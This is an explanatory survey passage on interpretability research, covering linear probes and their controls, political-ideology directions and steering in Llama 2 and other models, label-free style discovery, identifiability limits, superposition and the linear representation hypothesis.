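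Later training can also teach a model a name for something it already does. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model to answer in capital letters when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then used these names in a second experiment, on answers that were both in Spanish and in capitals. A model trained on such answers normally picks up both habits. If the training prompts say "You always speak in Spanish", the model later writes in capitals but goes back to English when the instruction is removed. The researchers think the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's usual language less. Unlike the random website strings, which needed no meaning to be useful, prompts that relied on the invented names had this effect only after the model had learned what the names stood for.

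A model can have both a concept and a description of it without connecting the two well. Castillo and colleagues built a model with 844 controls, each with a written description of the kind of text it stood for. They tried to set the controls for a new concept by choosing those whose descriptions best matched a one-sentence request. The resulting settings were almost unrelated to those obtained from labelled examples of the concept, with a cosine similarity of 0.03. Training a correction on other concepts raised the similarity to 0.41. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports a related result in ordinary models, where instructions and examples for the same task work through different, partly overlapping mechanisms.

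The sceptic's objection therefore implies that if researchers removed every passage that describes a text as formal, a model should still come to represent formality. A few formal sentences in the prompt should still produce more of the same, but asking for "a formal letter" should work less well. The effect might be small in a large model, which could learn the word from the few mentions that the filter missed. When Briakou and colleagues replaced the documents that contained translations, the score for translating major languages into English fell from 12.5 to 5.1 in a model with one billion parameters, but only from 24.0 to 22.2 in one with eight billion.

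## Is the concept in the model or supplied by the researcher?

Much of the evidence that models represent concepts nobody labelled comes from probes, which researchers train on labelled texts. The activations contain thousands of numbers, so a probe may separate those texts by something the researcher did not intend and the model never uses.

Suppose the formal examples are solicitors' letters and the casual ones are text messages between friends, and a probe sorts them almost perfectly. It may have found formality, but it may also have found legal topics or long sentences, or memorised the examples. Control tasks, transfer to new data and causal tests can each rule out some of these possibilities.

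### What each check excludes

A linear probe with 4,000 weights can usually fit any labelling of 4,000 texts, even a random one, so a perfect score on its training texts isn't evidence that the model represents the concept. Researchers therefore test probes on new texts, but memorising words can still raise a probe's score if the same words recur. A second probe trained on random labels, like the one Wang and colleagues used, can check for this. In Hewitt and Liang's 2019 version, called a control task, each word keeps the same random label wherever it occurs, so the second probe can do well only by memorising words.

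A simpler version shuffles the real labels among the texts. If the probe's accuracy then falls to chance, its success with the real labels must come from something in the activations that correlates with those labels. In the example, that something could still be the legal topics.

In a transfer test, the researcher trains the probe on one kind of text and applies it unchanged to another. If a probe meant to detect formality had instead learned to detect legal topics, it should fail to separate formal from casual messages about football. But the test can't rule out an alternative that still varies with the concept in the new data. If the formal football messages also have longer sentences, a probe for sentence length will pass.

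Neither check shows that the model uses what the probe found. Showing that requires a causal test, such as deleting the direction, as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment. Even then, the result doesn't identify the concept, because deleting a direction for legal topics would also make formal words like "regarding" less likely.

### The politics of 552 lawmakers

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, applied versions of all three checks to political ideology. They measured ideology with DW-NOMINATE, a score that political scientists calculate from votes in the US Congress. The score runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and lawmakers who vote together get similar scores. The data covered 552 politicians from the 2019–2021 Congress, including the president.

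Kim and colleagues asked a chat model, Llama 2 7B, to generate a statement by each politician, and started its answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activations at this point, before the model had written anything. Each of the model's 32 layers has 32 attention heads, which work in parallel and each produce a short list of numbers. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each of the 1,024 heads. They trained the probes on half of the politicians, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

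The measure of success was rank correlation, which is 1 if a probe puts the politicians in exactly the right order and about 0 if its order is random. The best head in Llama 2 reached 0.854, and the best heads in two other chat models, Mistral and Vicuna, reached 0.846 and 0.861. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised the figure for Llama 2 to 0.870.

Small neural networks used as probes did hardly better than linear probes, with best scores of 0.855 in Llama 2, 0.872 in Vicuna and 0.838 in Mistral. The comparison matters because a neural network could compute the concept itself from other information in the activations, whereas a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of them.

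When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the best head in Llama 2 reached only 0.15, roughly what the best of 1,024 useless probes should reach by chance. They also cubed the scores, which keeps their order but changes their spacing. The rank correlation stayed at 0.84, but the share of the variation the probe explained fell from 82% to 61%. The activations therefore matched the original spacing better than the distorted one.

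A third control replaced each score y with sin(10y), which rises and falls about three times between −1 and 1. The new score still partly separates the parties. For example, a Democrat at −0.4 gets 0.76 and a Republican at 0.5 gets −0.96. This may explain why the best probe reached 0.55, which seems high for an arbitrary quantity.

For the transfer test, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 2 similar prompts about 400 American news outlets and applied the 32 best probes without retraining them. They compared the results with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which has politically balanced panels judge individual articles. The rank correlation was 0.798 for Llama 2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. News outlets don't vote in Congress, so the probes can't have succeeded merely by retrieving memorised voting scores.

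The probes transferred less well to 411 political parties around the world (0.531). The figure was above 0.9 in Australia and New Zealand but negative in some other countries. The probes therefore found something closer to the American idea of left and right than to a universal one.

### Remembered names

These prompts all name a politician, a news outlet or a party, and contain almost nothing else about politics. The probes may therefore detect what the model has learned about a name, especially party membership, rather than a stance it infers from a text.

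Party membership alone could account for most of the probes' rank correlation of 0.854. Suppose Congress is split equally between two parties whose scores do not overlap. A probe that ranked every Democrat as more liberal than every Republican, but ordered the members of each party at random, would get a rank correlation of 0.75. To reach 0.854, it would also need a correlation of about 0.4 within each party. The probes must therefore pick up some differences within parties, such as the one between Elizabeth Warren and Joe Manchin.

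Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested how much the names contribute by asking models to reverse the letters of each politician's name. This task has nothing to do with politics, yet the best probes still did well:

| Prompt | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate a statement by the politician | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Reverse the letters of the name | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

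The figures in the second row are close to what party membership alone would give. The models seem to retrieve a politician's party whenever they read the name, whether or not the task requires it.

Probes for 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004 reached only 0.42 to 0.67. Probes for American lawmakers from the same years scored about as high as those for recent ones, so the age of the data doesn't explain the low European scores. Nourji suggests that the European politicians probably appear less often in English text, which could lower the scores if the probes depend on the model remembering names.

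But the request for a political statement seems to bring in something beyond recognition of the name. Nourji also compared how well each head did on the different tasks. The heads that were good at ranking American lawmakers were mostly also good at ranking European ones, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 between the two sets of results. The correlations with the name-reversal task were only 0.48 to 0.62.

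Zhang's thesis (2026), *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, shows that a probe can partly predict voting scores from inputs that state no political position. Using a model that processes both text and images, Zhang trained probes on the text prompts and applied them to official portraits of 550 members of Congress. The results correlated with the members' voting scores at 0.54. Zhang acknowledges that the model may have recognised some of the faces. It may also have picked up differences in sex, age and race between the parties.

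### Political text without names

Kim and colleagues also ran their probes on policy essays, one token at a time. In an essay that gave both sides of the immigration debate, the probe's output moved towards the liberal end when the text discussed the benefits of immigration and towards the conservative end when it discussed the problems. They presented this as an illustration and left systematic testing for later. Others have since trained a new probe on politicians' tweets, and it predicts the writer's party well (*The Amplifying Mirror*, 2026).

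The causal test is better evidence that the probes found more than politicians' names. Kim and colleagues prompted the three models to write statements on nine issues, such as gun control and climate change, without naming any politician. As the models wrote, they added multiples of the probes' directions to the most predictive attention heads. GPT-4o rated how liberal or conservative each of the 1,134 statements was, and its ratings on a sample of 21 agreed closely with the average ratings of ten people. When they steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between the strength of steering and the slant of the text was 0.61 in Llama 2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna.

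Steering Llama 2 also worked on a nuclear energy law and a car workers' strike that came after its training data ended, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.47. The model could not have been repeating positions it had read on those events. The directions came from prompts containing little more than names, but they also affect the stance of text on new subjects. This suggests that Llama 2 represents a politician's reputation and the slant of an argument in partly the same way.

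In the same experiments, probes on heads in layers 22 to 32 of Llama 2 also predicted the voting scores, but steering those heads had no significant effect on slant. The correlation was −0.02, compared with 0.54 for the earlier layers. Probes alone would have given a researcher no reason to treat the two groups of heads differently.

Steering can also have unexpected effects on other tasks. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) used the same method to steer models as they judged whether political statements leaned liberal or conservative. When steered to the left, Llama 2 called most of the statements conservative, as a left-wing reader might, while Llama 3.1 mostly called more of them liberal. Zhang also asked the models how a liberal or a conservative would vote in a presidential election. The simulated liberals chose Joe Biden regardless of the steering,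 and steering Llama 2 to the right made its simulated conservatives more likely to choose Biden as well.

These results are evidence against a single concept of ideology that every political task draws on. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can confuse several concepts, and they use several dimensions instead. Kim and colleagues chose the single axis in their experiment themselves, by taking the first dimension of the voting scores as their target. A probe trained on views about tax or religion might have worked as well. The experiment shows that the models contain information about American ideology, but not that they organize political information along this axis.

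### Thirty answers to one prompt

A researcher can also look for concepts without choosing them in advance. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) had a model answer the same prompt 30 times, with enough randomness in the choice of tokens to make the answers differ. They averaged the second-to-last layer's activations over each answer, which gave them 30 points in activation space. They then found the direction along which the points spread out most, and the direction at right angles to it with the next largest spread. The same kind of calculation separated the four formal and casual words in the co-occurrence table.

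They repeated this for 20 prompts, which gave 40 axes. To name each axis, they steered the model in both directions along it, gave the two resulting texts to another language model, Llama 3 8B, and prompted it to describe the main difference in style in one word. For a message celebrating a project launch, one axis ran from "Hey Team!" to "Greetings esteemed colleagues", and Llama's label was "formality".

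Separately, eight people listed the styles they wanted to adjust for each prompt. An axis counted as a match if its name was close enough in meaning to one of their requests. As a baseline, Mallavarapu and Gu looked for the main axes in the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a whole text into a list of numbers.

| Where the axes came from | Axes that matched a requested style |
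|---|---|
| Activations of Qwen3.5-4B | 72.8% |
| Text encoder | 38.4% |
| Activations of DeepSeek-7B | 35.3% |

The text encoder's main axes mostly reflected length and shared vocabulary. If the match rate came only from generous scoring, the encoder should have done about as well as Qwen. The styles people ask for therefore seem to be among the largest differences between Qwen's answers, at least in that layer.

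However, the method is label-free only until the naming step. The researchers told the Llama model to name a style rather than the subject matter, so it would have produced a style word even for an axis that mainly tracked topic or length. They did not control for length, and the formal launch message was also much longer than the casual one. Still, when the same eight people rated the names against the steered texts, 75.6% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, so most of the names at least described a visible difference.

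The 72.8% match rate depends on the scoring rule as well as the model. Each person made about four requests per prompt, so each name had roughly 30 chances to match. In a single run with Qwen, 62.5% of the axes matched under the standard rule, but only 25% did when the words had to be identical. Some leniency is reasonable, since "snarkiness" is a fair match for "sarcasm".

DeepSeek may still represent style despite its low score. Its two main axes mostly reflected formatting, and Mallavarapu and Gu did not look at the smaller ones. A model can represent and use a concept even if that concept is not one of the two largest sources of variation.

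### Why unlabelled data leaves a choice

There is a mathematical limit to what any such method can find. Suppose formality and warmth are independent of each other, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. We can plot every text as a point, with formality on one axis and warmth on the other. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new axes measure formality plus warmth and formality minus warmth. These two measures are also independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. Either pair, taken as the real causes of the text, would predict exactly the same texts in the same proportions, so the texts alone can't show which pair is the right one.

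In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved that, for any two or more independent, continuous factors, infinitely many other sets of factors mix all of the originals and produce exactly the same data. More data or a better algorithm therefore can't identify the "true" factors. Unsupervised learning can do so only with further assumptions about the data or the kind of model that produced them.

### What next-token prediction can recover

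Liu and colleagues set out assumptions under which next-token prediction recovers hidden concepts, in a limited sense. They assume that concepts are discrete, so that a text is formal or casual with nothing in between, and that the context affects the next token only through the concepts. The second assumption makes "concept" a very broad term, covering everything in the context that helps predict the next token, including grammar and topic.

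They also assume that training has fully succeeded, so that the model's probabilities are the true ones. And they require the context and the next token together to almost determine the concepts, which is plausible for the formality of a long letter but less so for the sincerity of a short review.

The remaining conditions concern the vocabulary. It must contain a set of tokens whose stored lists differ in as many independent ways as the activations have entries. Liu and colleagues point out that randomly initialised lists will almost certainly meet this condition. Swapping one token in the set for another must also barely change which concepts are likely, whether one sees the token alone or together with the context. "Furthermore" and "gonna" could hardly both belong to such a set, because swapping them would change how formal the text is likely to be.

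Under these conditions, the model's final activations approximately determine weighted sums of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader of the context would give to every possible combination of concepts, and those sums approximately determine the activations. In simulations, a linear classifier recovered the hidden variables more accurately as the number of observed variables grew, which fits the condition that the text should almost determine the concepts.

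The weights in these sums are unknown, so the entries of the activations need not correspond to separate concepts. Suppose a text has final activations (2, 1), where the first number measures formality and the second measures stance, and a token has the stored list (1, 3). Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives the token a score of 2 + 3 = 5. Another model could add the text's second number to its first, giving (3, 1), and subtract the token's first number from its second, giving (1, 2). The score is still 3 + 2 = 5, but the text's first number now mixes formality with stance. If the second model does this for every text and token, it makes the same predictions as the first.

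A probe can undo this mixing, because training it on labelled examples of formality will teach it to subtract the second number from the first. A method without labels lacks the examples that would lead it to this subtraction. The mixing also changes which direction has the largest spread, so Mallavarapu and Gu's method could find different axes in two models that make identical predictions.

There is another ambiguity, because the theorem concerns combinations of concepts. Suppose texts are either formal or casual and either left-wing or right-wing, with all four combinations equally common. We could describe the same four kinds of text by formality and a different property, which a text has if it is formal and left-wing or casual and right-wing. This odd property is also independent of formality, and the four probabilities stay the same, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer stance to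 it.

Word use may be a reason to prefer describing text by stance and formality. Whether a word like "pro-life" appears depends mostly on stance, in both formal and casual text. In the alternative description, it depends on both of that description's properties. We could therefore prefer the description in which each word depends on the fewest concepts, but that is an extra assumption of the kind Locatello and colleagues showed to be necessary.

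Researchers often use a related assumption when they train sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Liu and colleagues compared these features with labelled probes for 27 contrasts that people had built to differ in a single concept. They picked the best-matching feature for each contrast, but the average correlation was still below 0.8 for all four kinds of autoencoder. The features found without labels resembled the human concepts but did not reproduce them.

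### An analysis without hidden concepts

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) analyses what training recovers, without assuming that any true concepts exist. Its main result is that if a model predicts well, the lists of numbers it stores for two tokens are similar when the tokens occur in similar contexts and different when they don't. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, which the model was never told about, the distances between groups had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts. The result gives a precise form, for models that read whole contexts, to the old idea that words can be understood from the words they appear with.

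The guarantee is weak for rare words. Wang measures the difference between two tokens' contexts on a scale from 0 to 1, and the possible error is the square root of the ratio of the prediction error to the rarer token's frequency. If that token appears once in every 10,000 tokens, the average prediction error would have to be a millionth of a nat to bring the possible error down to 0.1. Many words that mark a style are rarer than that, so the theorem guarantees little about any one of them.

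Wang also shows that the mixing example works for any invertible linear change to the activations. Some network designs, such as those that apply the same block of layers repeatedly, can favour certain versions of the activations over others. But these designs may still not favour one rotation over another, and the example needed only a rotation to replace formality and warmth with two mixtures of them.

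For a linear probe, Wang divides the avoidable error into two parts. One comes from pretraining and depends on how well weighted sums of the activations can express the evidence for the concept. The other comes from having a limited number of labelled examples. More labels reduce only the second part, so they can help a researcher find a concept that is already in the activations but can't add one that is missing.

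## Why concepts take the form of directions, and how far they do

A linear probe can read a concept only if some weighted sum of the activations tracks it. At the output of a language model, weighted sums are all that counts. The formula for next-token probabilities divides by the same sum for every token. If we divide one token's probability by another's, that sum cancels:

log [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

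Here f(x) is again the final list of activations for the text x, and g(y) is the stored list for token y. The log-odds between two tokens therefore depend only on how far the activations lie along the fixed direction given by the difference between their stored lists.

Suppose the lists have just two entries, and a researcher adds the vector (0.7, 0) to the final activations:

| Choice | Difference between stored lists | Change in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
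|---|---|---|---|
| "do not" over "don't" | (2, 0) | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| "purchase" over "buy" | (2, 1) | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| "cat" over "dog" | (0, 3) | 0 | 1 |

If "do not" and "don't" were equally likely before, the vector makes "do not" about four times as likely as "don't", as it is among the formal writers in the letter example. The vector changes the style but not the topic. It would change these odds by the same factors after any text, because the stored lists don't depend on the text.

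Some arrows from a casual word to a formal one would work less well. The arrow from "buy" to "purchase" is (2, 1). Adding 0.28 times this arrow also multiplies the odds of "purchase" by about 4, but it shifts the topic as well as the formality, because it multiplies the odds of "cat" over "dog" by 2.3.

### Measuring a concept and changing it

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), Park, Choe and Veitch separated three claims that researchers often treated as one. The first is that the vector from one word to the other points in the same direction for every pair of words that differ only in a given concept. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept, and the third is that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others.

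They proved that if the arrows are parallel, the concept can be measured. For every pair of words, the log-odds equal the activations multiplied by the shared arrow and by a positive number that depends on the pair. An ordinary probe trained on French texts that were mostly about men might partly detect men, but the arrow from English words to their French equivalents would not.

A steering vector must instead give a positive number when multiplied by the concept's own arrow, and zero when multiplied by the arrow of any concept that can vary independently. Language and gender can vary independently, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. In the table, (0.7, 0) gives zero with the cat-and-dog arrow, but (2, 1) does not. The best vector for reading a concept can therefore differ from the best one for changing it even in theory, as Sadeghi and Becker found in practice.

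Park and colleagues also found a change of coordinates that makes the two vectors coincide and puts independent concepts at right angles. They estimated it from how the stored lists vary across the vocabulary and tested it on Llama 2 7B. But the right angles are weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that they occur practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't, and Lee and colleagues point out that even random vectors are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. The results about measuring and steering don't depend on those angles.

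A bigger problem for style is that the theory describes concepts through pairs of single tokens. Much of a letter's formality comes from longer phrases and the order of its sentences, and even "do not" is usually more than one token. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) avoids this restriction by starting from differences between the activations for whole texts.

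### Why different word pairs should share a direction

The output formula doesn't require the arrows for different formal words to be similar. Training could have produced the arrow (2, 0) for choosing "do not" over "don't" and (0, 2) for choosing "purchase" over "buy". Formality would then be two separate tendencies, and a researcher would have to change both numbers to get formal text.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give two reasons why this doesn't happen. In their simplified picture of language, every token stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts. The context settles some of these and leaves others open. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female, so "king" and "queen" both remain possible.

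Their first reason concerns the log-odds. Take the words "mother", "mum", "father" and "dad", and suppose that in every context that leaves formality open, the formal word is three times as likely as its casual partner. For each of these contexts, a well-trained model then satisfies

f(x) · (g(mother) − g(mum)) = log 3 = f(x) · (g(father) − g(dad))

Subtracting one side from the other shows that the two arrows must be the same, except for differences that have no effect in any of these contexts. The reasoning is similar to that for arithmetic with word vectors, where formality added a fixed amount to the logarithm whatever the gender.

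The condition holds if the concepts are independent. Jiang and colleagues admit that independence is too strict an assumption for real language. Formality, for example, varies with topic. When concepts depend on each other, Jiang and colleagues can show only that the arrows for a concept lie in a space with few dimensions, which allows more than one direction.

The other reason comes from gradient descent, the usual method of lowering the loss in small steps. Suppose the next word is certain to be formal in some contexts, which have the activations (1, 0), and certain to be casual in others, which have the activations (−1, 0). Two arrows from casual to formal words start at small random values, (0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, −0.2). They point in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.71.

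Training changes only the first entry of each arrow, because the second makes no difference in either kind of context. If the casual word never appears in a formal context, its ideal probability there is zero. The model can approach zero only by making the first entry larger, so training never quite finishes. When that entry reaches 5, the casual word is less than a hundredth as likely as the formal one. The arrows are then (5, 0.3) and (5, −0.2), and their cosine similarity is above 0.99.

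Jiang and colleagues prove that in this kind of simplified problem the arrows become exactly parallel in the limit. If the activations for the contexts are trained too, and all the vectors start at right angles to each other and equal in length, the arrow from casual to formal contexts also lines up with the arrow from casual to formal words. The same direction would then work for both measuring formality and steering it.

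But a formal style rarely rules a word out. The formal writers in the letter example still use "don't" a fifth of the time, so the first entry would stop growing at about 1.39. The arrows would then be (1.39, 0.3) and (1.39, −0.2), with a cosine similarity of 0.94. Most of the alignment in this example comes from starting with small numbers, and endless growth in the first entry adds only the rest.

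### Simulations and a check on Llama 2

To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated random sets of three to seven yes-or-no concepts, many of which depended on one another. They hid some of the concepts in each example and trained a model to predict the full combination from those left visible. For each concept, they then compared the arrows between pairs of combinations that differed only in that concept.

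Cosine similarity averaged between 0.97 and 1.00 for the tokens' stored lists and between 0.97 and 0.99 for the contexts' activations. The arrows for tokens and contexts matched each other about as closely. In further tests, the arrows stayed roughly parallel when the training data omitted some contexts or combinations, and when the model had fewer dimensions than there were concepts. Since the concepts were often dependent, the log-odds condition can't explain all of these results. But every concept that the researchers left visible had a certain value, so the data contained the zero probabilities that the second mechanism requires. Real text seldom gives such clear evidence about style.

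Jiang and colleagues checked Llama 2 7B using sentences from books in two languages, such as French and Spanish. They averaged the difference between the activations for each sentence and its translation, then compared the resulting direction with the directions between single words for 27 concepts. The direction for French and Spanish sentences was closer to the one for French and Spanish words than to those for unrelated concepts, but the similarities were well below those in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language is more complicated than their model, and that an abstract concept may not lie along a single line. The concepts they tested were mostly grammatical changes, genders and translations, and did not include formality or stance.

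### Fitting many concepts into one space

A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a model trained on the internet has far more than 4,000 concepts to represent. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. The network represents the concepts as directions that are only roughly at right angles, which causes some interference between them.

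"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a tiny network trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. The network stored more features when they were present less often. When all five were nearly always present, it gave the two most important ones directions at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

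Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings along the five arrows are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The network can subtract 0.31 from each and replace negative results with zero, which leaves only the first feature. But if the first and third features are present together, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the absent second feature reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The same step then removes both features that are present and keeps the absent one. Superposition therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together.

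*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves bounds on this trade-off. Suppose a layer stores m features, of which at most k are present in any one text, and linear probes must recover all of them with little error. The number of dimensions needed is at most proportional to k² log m, and the paper also proves that this bound can't be improved much. Going from a thousand stored features to a million doubles this figure, while doubling k quadruples it. If the features can be read by non-linear methods, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. Storing concepts as directions thus takes fewer dimensions than making them readable by linear probes, and a concept could be stored as a direction that no linear probe reads well.

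Formality is unusual because every text has some degree of it. By analogy with the five features, we would expect a model to give it a direction with little interference. A stance on one town's road closures, by contrast, could share space with thousands of other rare concepts or go unrepresented. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that as the same toy network gets wider, the number of features it represents rises continuously until it represents them all. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far results from such small networks apply to real ones.

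### Before the last layer

The proofs by Park, Jiang and their colleagues start from the output formula, so they cover only the last layer. Yet Tigges and colleagues found sentiment easiest to steer in the middle layers, and Kim and colleagues found the same for political slant. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six properties, including pessimism and truthfulness, in a 28-layer model, where both probing and steering worked best at layer 15. They also note that most of the non-linear representations found so far were in the last layer. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the proofs, and Lee and colleagues list it as an open problem.

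Elhage and colleagues give a general reason to expect every layer to represent concepts as directions. A typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can pick out a concept stored as a direction in one step. A concept stored in a more complicated form would take several layers to decode, which they think is generally inefficient.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) turn this into a theorem in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. If part of a transformer reads a concept through a weighted sum of activations, then two texts that give the same reading have activations that differ only at right angles to the weights. Everything relevant to that reading must therefore lie along one direction, which is the same for every text. The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the model reads the concept through a weighted sum, which is most of what needs explaining. Transformers do have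 such readers in every layer, because attention passes information between positions through linear maps, but they also have non-linear readers.

The experiment by Saurez and colleagues is more informative than the theorem. They trained a small transformer to do division on a clock with 97 hours and replaced its usual output layer with a non-linear network. Earlier researchers had found that transformers with the usual output layer arrange the numbers in a circle for such tasks. In one run with the non-linear network, the model answered about 95% of new questions correctly, but its numbers formed no circle and a linear probe was only about 20% accurate. In other runs, the circle did appear and the probe succeeded. So a non-linear output network allows representations that a linear probe can't read well, but doesn't require them. Clock arithmetic is very different from style, but the result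 supports the idea that the form a concept takes depends on how the model reads it out.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied the middle layers directly, using facts such as that Osaka is part of Japan and that a dolphin is a mammal. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear method identified the right parent category for between 52% and 93% of new examples, depending on the subject area. To test whether the model used this information, they subtracted one category's vector and added another's, for instance to make the model treat Paris as part of Germany. This worked in 35% to 67% of cases. But the information took up 150 to 250 dimensions, and the dimensions for places differed from those for people or organisms. So although a linear method could read a thing's category, no single direction led from things to their categories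 in every subject area.

### Directions that fade during training

Zhao and colleagues' experiments with toy languages may help explain why the middle layers differ from the last. Early in training, the activations for red things grouped together, but they later moved towards equal spacing. The researchers measured this mainly in the last layer, so the grouping by meaning could remain in earlier layers while the activations near the output came to reflect only the answer.

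Equal spacing destroys shared directions without destroying the information. Suppose a model ends up with these activations:

- red circle: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- red square: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- blue circle: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- blue square: (0, 0, 0, 1)

The arrow from blue to red is (1, 0, −1, 0) for circles and (0, 1, 0, −1) for squares. The two arrows are at right angles, so adding the one learned from circles would not turn a blue square red. Yet a probe with the weights 1, 1, −1 and −1 separates red from blue perfectly. Another probe would do just as well at separating red circles and blue squares from blue circles and red squares, a grouping nobody would call a concept. A probe can therefore score perfectly even if the model no longer represents red as a property that circles and squares share.

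Zhao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in two more complex languages. In the first, the last word of a sentence depended on the types of its subject and verb, much as a cat is more likely to eat tuna than a cookie. In the second, the last word depended on the type of an earlier word, whose position varied with the sentence's structure. The grouping took longer to appear in this second language, and the narrowest models kept more of it.

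They also reproduced the effect in a much simpler network that ignores word order and has no attention. They proved that there, under certain starting conditions, the first step of gradient descent makes contexts with shared attributes more alike, even though every context has just one answer. The network builds its activations from the words in the context, so training on one context also changes the activations for others that contain the same words. This helps explain how a model groups long contexts that never recur, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis's co-occurrence theory could not explain.

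The fading took up to 10,000 passes through the same data, and it is unknown whether it happens to any degree in large language models. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the first few words of a document recur with different continuations, and that these short contexts might help establish the grouping.

### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that models represent all the concepts they use as directions, and the weak form is that they represent some of them this way. The strong form is false if a direction means a single line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week and the months on circles. At least for the months, the seasonal pattern of word use explains why. Lee and colleagues list other exceptions, including numbers that lie on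 a spiral.

Defenders can reply that a linear representation may have more than one dimension. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Olah and Jermyn argued in 2024 that linearity depends on whether features add together and scale. On this view, a month can be a point on a circle in two dimensions, because the model can add its vector to those of other features, and a longer vector means that the month is more strongly present. This definition doesn't cover one kind of recurrent network, in which each token position corresponds to one of a set of nested shells, like the layers of an onion. Making such a vector longer would change which position it stands for.

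The weak form has the opposite problem, since it is hard to see what could refute it. If a concept turns out not to be a direction, a defender can always answer that the claim covered only some concepts. The defender can also redefine the concept, which is sometimes the right thing to do. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62% to 75% accurate, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move were 99% accurate. The model represented the board linearly, but relative to the player about to move rather than by color, as people had first described it.

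To make the hypothesis testable, Lee and colleagues propose that each claim should also specify the acceptable error in advance. For formality, the claim might be that a linear probe on layer 15 of a particular model will sort at least 95% of a given set of emails correctly. That claim could turn out to be wrong, but it wouldn't cover other models or text messages. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also concludes that there is a family of hypotheses, each with a different rule for which representations count as the same. For example, if two models count as the same whenever a linear change can turn the activations of one into those of the other, the angle between formality and warmth has no meaning.

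Formality and sentiment are better candidates for a single line than months are, because they run from low to high and don't repeat. But a single line can't represent the part of sentiment that Du and colleagues found varies with the tone.

### Directions that depend on the conversation

The direction from one token's output vector to another's is the same for every text, but a direction found in the middle of the network with one kind of text can represent something else in another, even within a single conversation.

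In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separated true answers from false ones in Gemma 3 27B, a Google chat model. They gave it yes-or-no questions with each answer filled in, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and trained a probe on the activations at the word "yes" or "no". They then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two wrong answers. On new questions, the probe mostly classified false answers as true and true ones as false. A direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way.

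The probe might simply have detected the answer that the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore trained a new one on examples from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to find something that tracked the truth in both. They tested it after a conversation about whether the model was conscious and another in which the model came to describe itself as a god. It still worked on general questions, but reversed on questions about the subject of the conversation, such as whether the model had subjective experiences. The model's own answers changed too:

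| Questions | With no conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% correct in both cases |
| Consciousness | 86.4% correct | 36.4% correct |
| Chakras and divinity | 77.8% correct | 0% correct |

Replaying a script from another source had much the same effect as a conversation the model wrote itself. When the script was an argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and one denying it, the probe's ratings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories on similar themes changed the ratings much less. The conversations also had much less effect in a smaller version of Gemma, with 4 billion parameters.

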